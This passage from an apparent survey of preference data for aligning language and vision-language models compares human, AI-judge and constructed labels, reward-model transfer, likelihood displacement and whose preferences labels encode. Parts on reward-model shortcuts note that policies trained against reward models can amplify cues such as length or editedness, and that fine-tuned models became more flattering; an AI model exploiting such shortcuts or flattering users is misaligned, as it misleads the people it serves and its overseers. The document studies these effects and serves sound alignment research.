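*Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, a 2025 survey by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, describes a later method, OPA-DPO, that tries to avoid this problem. GPT-4V corrects the model's own answers, and the model first learns to imitate the corrected versions, so that they resemble its own output by the time preference training starts.

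The quality of the judge matters too. When LLaVA 1.6-7B judged its own answers to the POVID prompts, its MMHal-Bench-V score stayed at 2.72 and its MM-Vet score fell to 40.73. With the larger judge, the scores were 2.94 and 43.26.

### Human against AI labels in text

Text allows a cleaner test, because a person and an AI judge can label the same pairs of responses. Lee, Phatale and colleagues ran the best-known early version in 2023. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports that on summaries and helpful dialogue, human evaluators had no statistically significant preference between the model trained on human labels and the one trained on AI labels. They rated the model trained on AI labels as more harmless.

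Such a result rules out a large difference but not a small one. The same review cites later findings that AI feedback sometimes made answers more harmless but less correct.

*RLTHF* (2025) repeats the comparison with DPO and newer judges. Its figures are win rates for the trained model, measured relative to a model without preference training:

| Labels | Anthropic's helpful-harmless data | Summaries |
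| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | not given | 56.4% |

On summaries, GPT-4o's labels were nearly as good as human ones, which closed most of the gap between human labels and those of the smaller judge. On Anthropic's dialogues, training on GPT-4o's labels did not improve the model.

The second result is surprising because Yeh and colleagues found these same human labels unreliable when they relabelled a sample. One possible explanation is that annotators' mistakes are partly random and cancel out over many pairs, whereas a single AI judge repeats the same mistakes. The 2025 review describes human feedback as noisy with little bias, and AI feedback as biased with little noise. That understates the bias in human labels, since people often reward flattery, but it fits this case.

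The nearest text equivalent for constructed pairs is delta learning, which worked as well as GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3 but failed when others tried it. Neither experiment included human labels.

### Where the labels disagree

If an AI judge agrees with people on 75% of pairs, models trained on the two sets of labels share three-quarters of their training data, and any difference in quality must come from the remaining quarter. Training only on the pairs where the labels differ would therefore show much more clearly which source is better.

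In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind, but both sets of labels relied on AI. One set was GPT-4's original scores in UltraFeedback. The other measured how close each answer was in meaning to a reference answer written by GPT-4o. They selected the 1% of examples on which the two sets conflicted most and trained LLaMA-3-8B on each set of labels.

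One of these examples is a question about who sings "Jim Dandy to the Rescue" in the film *Overboard*, with a request for a short answer. GPT-4 had given the correct answer, LaVern Baker, a score of 2.75, and had given 3.25 to an answer that named Cher and then went on to other questions. The comparison with the reference ranked the correct answer first by a wide margin.

Models trained on the reference-based labels did better on six of eight measures, usually narrowly, although Lee, Kim and colleagues describe the advantage as consistent. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, these labels raised the win rate from 25.6% to 28.8% with DPO but lowered it from 30.9% to 28.1% with SimPO, another training method. GPT-4o helped produce the reference-based labels and also graded the results.

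### How much comes from the teacher's answers

Excellent answers in the training data can also improve a model, independently of the preference labels. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two effects in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*.

One study tested a recipe common at the time, in which a model first learned to imitate GPT-3.5's answers and then trained with DPO on pairs judged by the stronger GPT-4. The second step often raised the win rate by more than ten points. But GPT-4 could also have written the answers itself. Models trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers to the same prompts matched or beat the full recipe for every base model tested. The result was similar when Claude was both writer and judge, and adding GPT-4's feedback after imitation of GPT-4 brought no significant improvement.

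Sharma and colleagues conclude that the gains from AI feedback came almost entirely from using a weak teacher for the first step. To give the feedback a good chance, they paired one answer from the teacher with one from the model in training, because this worked better than pairing two answers from the model.

This finding differs from Geng and colleagues' main results on delta learning, where preference training helped and imitation did not. The reason seems to be the strength of the teachers. GPT-4 was far ahead of the models that imitated it, while the teachers in the delta learning experiments were at best about as good as the model being trained. Preference labels are therefore most useful when no better teacher is available, which is the normal situation for a developer at the frontier.

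Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their result to human labels, which they did not test. Unlike a person, a language model may do more work comparing two long answers than writing one.

### The training method can change the order

Most of these comparisons use DPO, and other methods don't always give the same results. On the full POVID set, Amirloo and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO, a related method with a different loss. The LLaVA-Bench score rose from 78.63 to 82.34 and the MM-Vet score from 40.60 to 43.99. Both gains are larger than the gaps between POVID and VLFeedback in the matched comparison.

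*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trains a small classifier on a language model's internal activations and uses it to label the pairs in Anthropic's data. With DPO, these machine labels produced a worse model than the original human labels did, but a clearly better one than random labels. With IPO, people preferred the model trained on the machine labels.

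Reinforcement learning is harder with constructed pairs. When Amirloo and colleagues trained a reward model on POVID and optimised LLaVA 1.6 against it, LLaVA's answers collapsed. Training was stable with a reward model trained on VLFeedback, but the resulting model did not reliably beat plain DPO. The POVID reward model was also poor at scoring other kinds of pairs, so it may have learned to detect tampering rather than quality.

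### When an AI judge marks the exam

AI models grade many of the tests in this section, and they are often the same models that supplied the labels. Sharma and colleagues did this deliberately, using the same model and instructions to judge both the training pairs and the finished models, so that the test would match the training objective. This is a fair test of whether a model has learned its judge's preferences, but it cannot show whether people share those preferences.

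GPT-4V supplied the labels for VLFeedback, and GPT-4 is the usual grader for LLaVA-Bench, where the model trained on the full data set made its large gain. The same model got worse on three tests that compare short answers with a fixed key. Its score fell by 4.6 points on POPE and by nearly two points each on TextVQA and GQA, two sets of questions about images. Training may have taught the model to please GPT-4, or practice on long, free-form answers may have made it worse at short ones. The scores alone can't separate these two explanations.

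AI graders also make obvious mistakes. The original MMHal-Bench graded answers with a version of GPT-4 that wasn't given the photo, and Amirloo and colleagues disagreed with its scores in 21 of 96 cases. They therefore created MMHal-Bench-V and found that it matched human judgement better.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* offers some reassurance about AI judges. Four people not involved in the work compared 250 pairs of answers, and in all six comparisons between models they favoured the same model as the AI judge. If the pairs were evenly spread, each comparison used only about 42 of them, which is enough to confirm which model people preferred but not by how much. Checking all of the paper's results this way would have taken about 20,000 human judgements.

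One problem with human grading is that the result depends on how the question is asked. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that scoring two answers separately and choosing between them gave conflicting verdicts in 60% of comparisons, for both people and AI. The format also strongly affected how the trained models compared in the final evaluation.

### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would start with one current model and, say, 5,000 new prompts. The model would write two answers to each, and four sets of pairs would come from that single pool:

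1. An AI judge ranks the two answers.
2. People rank the same two answers.
3. People correct one of the answers, and the original becomes the rejected one.
4. An AI model inserts a believable error into each corrected answer.

The first two sets would differ only in their labels. The last two would have the same chosen answers and differ only in whether the rejected answers contain real or invented mistakes. A fifth set, with corrections by an AI model, would show whether the benefit of correction depends on a person doing it.

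If the AI judge and the human labelers agreed on 75% of the pairs, they would differ on the other 1,250. Training on only those pairs, once with the human labels and once with the AI labels, would give the clearest comparison between the two sources. Each run would need several random seeds and equal tuning, with both DPO and a second training method.

People who had no part in the labelling would then compare the finished models without knowing which was which. They would judge accuracy and helpfulness separately, so a model could not win by saying less. The experiment would need about 2,200 comparisons for each pair of models to have an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of 53% against 47%. With 250, it could reliably detect only a gap of about 59% to 41%, which is wider than most of the differences discussed here.

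## Whether labels from one source carry over to another

If an AI judge, a human corrector and a program that inserts errors all mark the better answer, a reward model trained on one source's labels should also recognise the better answers in the other two. Amirloo and colleagues tested this on the three data sets from their training comparison. They held back a small part of each set, trained a reward model on the rest, and counted how often it scored the chosen answer higher, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

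| Starting model | Trained on | POVID (inserted errors) | RLHF-V (human corrections) | VLFeedback (AI rankings) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA 1.5-7B | POVID | 99% | 24% | 56% |
| | RLHF-V | 12% | 86% | 52% |
| | VLFeedback | 61% | 54% | 81% |
| LLaVA 1.6-7B | POVID | 99% | 34% | 59% |
| | POVID and RLHF-V | 97% | 68% | 63% |
| | VLFeedback | 76% | 53% | 82% |

Each reward model does well on the kind of pair it trained on, but on other kinds most do little better than guessing. Surprisingly, some score far below 50%. A reward model that had learned nothing relevant to POVID would get about half of its pairs right, but the one trained on RLHF-V got 88% of them wrong. Chance is unlikely to explain such low scores. Even if a held-back set contained only 50 pairs, guessing would score 24% or lower less than once in a thousand tries.

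Labels from VLFeedback carry over best, which Amirloo and colleagues attribute to the dataset's size and variety. But even a reward model trained on 80,000 AI-ranked examples did barely better than chance on human corrections.

### Recognising the edit

Each POVID and RLHF-V pair consists of an original answer and an edited copy of it. The edited copy is the rejected answer in POVID and the chosen one in RLHF-V. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the reward models learned to tell edited text from originals. They word this loosely, suggesting that a reward model may prefer the original answer in both cases. But the original is the rejected answer in RLHF-V, so the figures make sense only if the reward model trained on that data learned to prefer the edited text.

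A reward model scores one answer at a time, so it can't find an edit by comparing the two versions. It may instead detect words that fit their surroundings less well than the rest. LLaVA had already trained on the reference answers in POVID, so GPT-4V's changes could stand out against familiar text. In RLHF-V, an annotator's phrase could stand out because a model wrote the text around it.

A small example shows how such a cue can push accuracy below 50%. Suppose a reward model scores an answer with a weighted sum of two features, how true it is and how edited it looks. In a POVID pair, the chosen answer is truer by 1 and looks less edited by 2, so subtracting the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's gives (1, −2). An RLHF-V pair gives (1, 2). The difference in editedness is larger than the difference in truth because editing is assumed to be easier to detect.

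If the weights start at zero, the first training step on POVID moves them in proportion to the difference, to (1, −2). The chosen answer's lead over the rejected one is then

$$\text{POVID: } 1\times 1 + (-2)\times(-2) = 5 \qquad\quad \text{RLHF-V: } 1\times 1 + (-2)\times 2 = -3$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, these leads correspond to a probability of 0.99 for the correct order in POVID and 0.05 in RLHF-V. The reward model assigns higher reward to truth, but the effect of editedness outweighs this in RLHF-V. With a cue of size $s$ instead of 2, the lead on RLHF-V would be $1 - s^2$, so the order flips only if $s > 1$, that is, if the editedness signal is stronger than the truth signal.

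Training on equal numbers of both kinds of pairs gives an average difference of (1, 0). Editedness cancels out, and the chosen answer leads by 1 in both data sets. However, POVID is about three times as large as RLHF-V, and averaging in that proportion gives (1, −1). The chosen answer then leads by 3 in POVID but trails by 1 in RLHF-V. Further training shrinks this imbalance, because pairs in the wrong order have more influence on the weights.

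Adding RLHF-V to the POVID training data raised the LLaVA 1.6 reward model's accuracy on human corrections from 34% to 68% and lowered its accuracy on POVID by two points. With LLaVA 1.5, training on the combined data gave 76% accuracy on human corrections, compared with 86% from training on RLHF-V alone.

The example fits the VLFeedback results less well. The reward models trained on the combined data ranked only 53% (LLaVA 1.5) and 63% (LLaVA 1.6) of the VLFeedback pairs correctly. Nobody edited those answers, so a model with any of the weights above should rank the truer one first. The reward models may have learned little about truth, or GPT-4V's rankings may depend heavily on qualities such as detail and helpfulness, which mostly stay constant within an edited pair.

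### The labels themselves agree

Another test by Amirloo and colleagues shows that the results in the table don't come from the sources disagreeing about what a good answer is. They asked two LLaVA 1.6 models to judge the held-back pairs without first training them on any preference labels. The 34-billion-parameter model picked the chosen answer in 98.6% of POVID pairs, 93.9% of RLHF-V pairs and 90.9% of VLFeedback pairs. A judge that relied on signs of editing could not do well on both POVID and RLHF-V.

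The smaller judge, LLaVA 1.6-7B, provides stronger evidence because it is also the starting model for half of the reward models in the table. It preferred the human correction 82% of the time when asked directly, but 34% of the time after reward training on POVID. The training seems to have introduced a bias that overrode the model's existing ability to pick the correction.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair. A judge compares both answers and can check the words that differ against the photo, whereas a reward model scores each answer alone. LLaVA 1.6's earlier training also included POVID's reference answers, which may have helped it recognise them.

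*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether text reward models can pick the one correct answer among four, so guessing gives 25%. In its factual questions, some wrong answers contain mistakes that models made on their own, and others come from models instructed to make subtle errors. Reward models scored lowest on these questions when all the wrong answers were natural. Deliberate errors may contain signs that they were planted, or they may be more obvious. Either way, a good score on planted errors overstates how well a reward model will catch natural ones.

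### Why DPO worked where reinforcement learning failed

In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores new, unedited answers from the policy. Amirloo and colleagues tried two algorithms with POVID's reward model, and both led to the collapse mentioned in the previous section. One was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual choice. The other, RLOO, draws several answers to each prompt and compares each one's score with the average of the rest. DPO on the same POVID pairs did not cause a collapse.

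The edit-spotting hypothesis would explain the difference. A reward model that mainly penalises signs of editing is little help on unedited text, and the policy can raise its score by exaggerating whatever the reward model associates with an original. DPO never scores new text. It makes GPT-4V's edited answers less likely, and if the policy would not have written them anyway, learning to avoid signs of editing does little harm. The policy still learns whatever the pairs convey about truth. The problem does affect DPO to some extent, since the policy did worse when the inserted errors had obvious marks.

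Amirloo and colleagues offer two other reasons why the VLFeedback reward model was stable: it had nearly five times as much data, and it was trained to rank answers that models had sampled, which was closer to how it was used in reinforcement learning. They didn't run reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on RLHF-V, so the experiment can't separate the effect of dataset size from that of editing.

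Even the VLFeedback reward model did not reliably predict benchmark performance. Policies that earned more reward scored no better than policies that a stronger penalty had kept near their starting point. Using this reward model also did not transfer VLFeedback's strengths. When it supplied all the rewards for reinforcement learning on POVID's prompts, the pattern of gains and losses resembled that of DPO on POVID, even though the reward model had not been trained on any POVID labels.

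### The same split in text

Melikidze and colleagues offer a way to check whether constructed text pairs also work better for DPO than for reward models. In their system, ActiveUltraFeedback, a set of small networks predicts a score for the answer each of 30 models gives to a prompt, and the spread of their predictions measures the uncertainty. A selection rule then picks two answers, an AI judge labels them, and the new labels improve the predictions for the next batch.

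The team compared several selection rules and also made pairs by delta learning, always treating Qwen3-32B's answer as better than Qwen3-0.6B's. Ai2 had paired the same two models for Olmo 3. On each data set, the team trained one model with DPO and a separate reward model, both starting from Tülu 3 8B before its preference training. The table gives the gains in points, measured on the average of four benchmarks for the DPO models and on RewardBench 2 for the reward models.

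| How the pairs arise | Gain with DPO | Gain as a reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two random answers, judged | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The two answers whose order is most uncertain, judged | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| The judge's best and worst of 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| The largest plausible gap in quality, judged | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The split recurs. Of the ten data sets the team tested, the constructed pairs were the best for DPO and the worst for reward models. They also produced poor reward models on three other collections of prompts. Choosing the most uncertain pairs had the opposite effect: it led to good reward models but almost no gain from DPO.

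Melikidze and colleagues blame a lack of diversity, since the same two models write every constructed pair. This agrees with Curci and colleagues' finding that length and formatting often reveal which of two models wrote an answer. A reward model can then learn to recognise Qwen3-32B. That doesn't help on RewardBench 2, which lists no Qwen3 model among its answer writers. Two other rules in the table also pair good answers with bad ones and produce the best reward models, so the large gap in quality can't be the problem. But those rules draw on 30 models and use a judge, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two matters more.

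The failure is milder than POVID's. Training on the Qwen3 pairs still raised the reward model's score from 29% to 39%, so some of what it learned carried over.

DPO and reward models also differ in how much data they need. DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either of the system's two new selection rules beat DPO on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 well-chosen pairs to match those trained on the full set without such selection.

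Narrow data may hurt DPO less than it hurts most training methods. When the team switched to IPO or SimPO, two related methods, the Qwen3 pairs lost much of their advantage. This doesn't hold for all constructed pairs, since IPO had done better than DPO on POVID.

### Good reward models that don't help the policy

A reward model can also recognise good answers from many sources and still fail to improve a particular policy. Malik and colleagues tested reward models with best-of-16 sampling, in which Tülu 3 8B writes 16 answers to each question and the reward model picks one, and with PPO training that starts from Tülu 3 8B. The last two columns below average different sets of benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

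| Reward model's starting model | Its preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tülu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Skywork and Tülu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

PPO with the reward model that had the highest benchmark score hardly improved the policy, which scored 54.1 before PPO. A reward model that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark raised the policy's score to 60.2, about the same as DPO on the Tülu pairs (60.3). Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores predicted best-of-16 results well (correlation 0.87), but for PPO they were mostly useful for telling very poor reward models from adequate ones.

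Malik and colleagues attribute the gap to lineage. They call a reward model "on-policy" if it descends from the same line of models as the policy, whereas on-policy data means answers written by the policy itself. The required match is close, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B started from the same base model and differ only in their later training. Prompts also matter, because the reward model trained only on Skywork data did worse when PPO used Tülu's prompts.

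It is less clear why lineage should matter so much. The Llama-based reward model was the best at choosing among Tülu's answers in the best-of-16 test, so it can evidently rank the policy's answers at the start of training. It may start to misrank them as PPO changes them. Or it may rank them correctly but give them nearly equal scores, which would leave PPO little to learn from. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training depends on the spread of scores as well as their order. The evidence is also thin, with only 17 PPO runs and three Llama-based reward models.

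Lineage doesn't explain the collapse with POVID, because in that case LLaVA 1.6-7B was both the policy and the starting model for the reward model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses "proxy gap" to mean the difference between a reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs and the quality of the policy it produces. The paper therefore checks its benchmark against results from both best-of-N sampling and PPO, and reports a much closer match than for other benchmarks.

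### Likelihood displacement

DPO doesn't need a separate reward model, but what the policy learns from stored answers must still generalize to the answers it writes itself. Likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer loses probability along with the rejected one, can interfere with this.

Razin and colleagues tested the problem with one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. This was harmless because most of the probability moved to variants such as "yes". When they trained the smaller OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. "No" and "Never" mean nearly the same thing, so training the model towards one and away from the other left little of their shared meaning in the update.

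For longer answers, the team measures similarity with a score called CHES. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. If $H_w$ is (3, 0) and $H_l$ is (0, 3), the score is 0 − 9 = −9. If $H_l$ is (2.9, 0.5), the score is 8.7 − 9 = −0.3. A higher score means more similar answers and a greater risk that the chosen answer loses probability. In real preference data, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other measures of similarity did not.

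When the two sums have the same length, the highest possible score is zero, and edited pairs should come close to it. DPO on POVID improved LLaVA's answers about which objects are in a photo, even though POVID should be dangerous by this reasoning. If displacement occurred there, much of the probability must have gone to acceptable answers.

Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals described in the first section, and worked better than adding a term to the training loss that directly rewards the chosen answer. The same filter would be awkward to use on edited pairs, because it might remove most of the data set.

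Displacement also affects questions outside the training set. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers both fell sharply on test data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests a mechanism. In its experiment, one training step on a pair also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the chosen one, and barely affected unrelated answers. This spillover is useful when training on "There are three cups" also makes "I can see three cups" more likely. But when the rejected answer is similar to the chosen one, lowering the probability of the rejected answer can also lower that of the chosen one.

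### Shortcuts and remedies

If reward models do rely on whether an answer was edited, this is one of many shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data without making an answer better. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, confident phrasing and stock expressions among the known shortcuts, and warns that training a policy against the reward model can amplify them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) traces the problem to limited preference data, which can fit several wrong standards just as well as the true one. In the example with two features, the POVID data alone fit "prefer the truth" and "prefer unedited text" equally well.

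Benchmarks can contain shortcuts as well. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for surface features that separate chosen from rejected answers, and applies it to RewardBench 2. One part of that benchmark tests whether an answer stays on topic, and its wrong answers are responses to slightly altered prompts. Nine of the ten strongest features there involved properties such as length and formatting rather than particular words. In the part on precise instructions, the search tested 95 candidate features and found none that mattered. Malik's team had built that part by taking all four answers to each prompt from the same model and using a program to check which ones followed the instruction. This suggests a way to build cleaner pairs, although the search may have missed cues it could not represent.

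Published remedies include averaging several reward models, scoring length separately from quality, and training objectives designed to withstand misleading cues. *DynaCF* objects that many of these methods require someone to identify the cue beforehand, and argues for checks that adapt to the reward model as it trains. The objection applies to editedness, which a developer watching for length and formatting would probably overlook. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tries to correct the reward model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which split that activity into separate features that a developer can adjust.

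Fixing the reward model seems to help the policy. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models that weighted substance above style produced policies that depended less on style after PPO. For edited pairs, the easiest remedy may be to mix corrections with corruptions (see the first table), so that whether a response was edited no longer predicts its label.

### A test of the hypothesis

Combined training is indirect evidence for edit-spotting, because it also adds data and a second kind of error. In a cleaner test, a model that wrote none of the answers would paraphrase both answers in every POVID and RLHF-V pair, told to preserve each claim, right or wrong. This would remove the difference in editing but keep the difference in truth, so both kinds of pair would become (1, 0) in the example with two features. A strong judge should still pick the chosen answer more than 90% of the time, which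 would confirm that the paraphrases kept the errors.

New reward models would then be trained on the paraphrased pairs. If the one trained on POVID scored well above 50% on RLHF-V, up from 24%, editing probably caused the original failure. If it still scored below 50%, the two data sets must conflict in some other way, perhaps in the length or level of detail of the preferred responses.

A second test needs no retraining. It compares correct answers with copies that have one phrase reworded without changing its meaning, for instance "three cups on the table" to "three cups standing on the table". Both versions are equally true, so a sound reward model should score the copy higher about half the time. If the hypothesis is right, the POVID reward model will tend to score the copies lower than the originals, and the RLHF-V reward model will tend to score them higher. With 500 pairs, the margin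 of error is about four percentage points, small enough to detect any sizeable preference.

Both a person and an AI model should do some of the rewording. If the POVID reward model gives lower scores only to the AI's versions, it has learned to recognise GPT-4V's phrasing instead of edits in general. That would explain a score near 50% on human corrections, but not a score of 24%.

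## Whose preferences the labels represent

A reward model could rank every kind of pair correctly and still learn only the preferences of whoever labelled its training data. This matters less for counting the cups in a photo than for replying to a personal message. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about healing taking time. Neither reply is a mistake, so the label depends on who gives it.

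### The people behind the early labels

Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, which many of the studies above used, contain 169,352 comparisons. According to Zhang and colleagues, these came from 115 annotators, an average of almost 1,500 each. Every comparison is in English. Only one annotator judged each prompt, and the published data don't show who gave which label, so nobody can tell from them whether disagreements follow age, religion or nationality.

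Labels also reflect the instructions that annotators receive. Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that OpenAI published the instructions it gave annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human rankings. The instructions include pages of guidance on ranking answers by helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Companies normally keep such documents private, so outsiders can't tell how far a label expresses the annotator's preference rather than the employer's.

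### What wider recruitment changed

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built the data set in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to show who prefers what. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and did not tell them what a good answer was. The participants filled in a survey about themselves and talked to 21 models, often about their values or a controversial topic. They rated up to four replies to each opening message on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

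The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this is noise, since even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings.

The team also simulated what happens when a few people choose one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose instead of a representative 100, the average American seemed to do slightly better, but non-white Americans did worse. Even the most popular model in the US sample would be a participant's first choice among four models only 45% of the time.

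Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, studied the replies people choose from. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and picked one of four replies to each. The team had prepared three of the four to reflect different values. One set of replies ranged from secular to traditional, and another from self-expression to "survival", an emphasis on economic and physical security.

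People's choices varied widely within every country, but the answers of 21 language models did not. In English, all 21 leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and their range covered only 41% of people's preference scores. When a model wrote four replies to the same request, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average.

Human and AI judges who rank answers can choose only among the ones they are given, so their labels can't show a preference for an answer that is missing. Correction could let an annotator write the missing answer, but only if the instructions allow it. RLHF-V's annotators changed only what the image did not support.

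A simpler remedy is to ask one model for four replies "that represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%. In a training experiment, DPO and other methods hardly moved a model towards any chosen set of values when the replies were ordinary samples, even from 21 models. With the more varied replies, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of comparisons with the original. A judge based on GPT-4o both labelled the training replies and decided these comparisons, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from varied replies but didn't measure whether people liked the outcome.

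The team then used this method to collect Community Alignment, a data set of human choices from the same five countries.

| | Anthropic's early data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Prompts with at least 10 annotators | none | none | 2,582 |

Neither of the newer collections represents the world's population. PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Community Alignment covers five countries, and only 2,215 of its annotators are in the groups the team balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

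### Different annotators, different traits

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, built a tool that measures which traits go together with being chosen. An AI model marks which answer in a pair is, for example, wordier, and the tool compares these marks with the annotators' choices:

$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ on the trait, and $\kappa$ is the agreement between the trait and the annotators' choices, corrected for chance. If one answer is clearly wordier in 80% of pairs and annotators choose the wordier answer in 60% of those, $\kappa$ is 0.2 and the strength is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$.

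The preference for wordiness was equally strong in a sample from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models. Arena users also favoured structured formatting (0.17) and factual correctness (0.11). PRISM's participants also liked long, confident and correct answers, but they preferred more polite and less casual language.

In a third collection, MultiPref, experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all labelled the same 10,000 pairs. That makes it easier to compare kinds of annotator:

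| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wordier | 0.30–0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22–0.23 | 0.25–0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10–0.11 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.17 |

The AI judge favoured the same traits as people, but more strongly, and its preferences were closer to those of the non-experts than to those of the experts. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judge may follow simpler rules of thumb. The figures are correlations, so annotators may have chosen longer answers because those answers contained more useful information.

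### When 60% prefer one answer

Suppose 60% of users prefer a secular reply and 40% prefer a religious one. If enough people vote on each such pair and the developer stores only the majority's choice, the secular reply wins every time. The resulting data set is the same as if everyone preferred the secular reply, so it trains the model to answer as if everyone did. An AI judge that perfectly predicted the majority would produce the same labels.

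Storing the choice of one randomly selected person per pair preserves the split. A reward model trained on these labels learns a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, correctly reflecting a mild preference for A. But the policy can still fail to preserve the split. According to the formula behind DPO in the first section, training multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is 0.1, this factor is about 58, so a policy that initially gave both replies equally often would end up giving A 98% of the time.

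If 60% of users prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B, giving everyone A gives 60% of them the reply they prefer. Giving A to a random 60% of users and B to the rest lowers that share to 52% on average (0.6² + 0.4²). Doing better than 60% requires offering both replies or finding out which one each user wants.

The damage also depends on whether the same people are always outvoted. If the minority changes at random from question to question, each user gets the reply they prefer about 60% of the time, but if it's always the same 40% of users, they never do.

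One way to serve both groups is to train on each person's labels separately. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries two years later. They preferred a model with a learned setting for each person to both an untuned model and one that only had a description of them in its prompt. But the model with learned settings did only marginally better than one trained with ordinary DPO on everyone's pooled labels.

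This may be because a prompt often reveals something about its author. Someone who asks for a prayer shows what kind of reply they want, and a model trained on pooled data can learn from that. The 60/40 problem is worst when the prompt gives no such clue. Both fine-tuned models also became more flattering, a known risk of training on human ratings.

### Whose opinions an AI judge reflects

An AI judge's average agreement with people shows little about which people it agrees with. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash matched human choices 68% to 70.5% of the time, but agreed with other AI judges about 82% of the time. Asking three AI judges is therefore a poor substitute for asking three people. The choice of judge still matters. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of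 its four judges favoured longer answers and the fourth did not.

Researchers often test whose opinions a model reflects by giving it survey questions that real people have answered. A common source is OpinionQA, which *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) describes as 500 contentious questions from US surveys, selected because groups answered them differently. These tests don't involve comparing two answers, so they are indirect evidence about preference labels.

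The errors are larger for some groups than for others. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) tested how well models predict individuals' survey answers. On abortion, the accuracy of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 ranged from 36% to 73% across American party and ideological groups, and was highest for Democrats and liberals. On capitalism, the model did badly with Chinese people who had low incomes or no degree. Low-income people made up 44% of that population.

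Models can also misjudge what readers respond to. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from the websites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes. They asked language models to write answers aimed at each level. When aiming higher, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. The real answers with more votes stood out more for emotion and memorable phrasing.

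A rule learned from the AI-written answers did not usefully predict real votes, with correlations between −0.10 and −0.04 for the four model families tested. This result shows what models write when asked to be popular, and they may choose differently as judges. Votes are also an imperfect measure of preference, and a developer might reasonably prefer a better-argued answer to one with more votes.

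### Asking the judge to play a person

A developer can try to represent a group by putting a persona, a description of one of its members, in the judge's prompt. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested six models with 640 personas on eight questions. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, the personas differed in the same direction as real people 29 to 51 times, depending on the model. On three of five questions in a separate US test, 97% to 100% of one model's personas gave the same answer, whatever their background.

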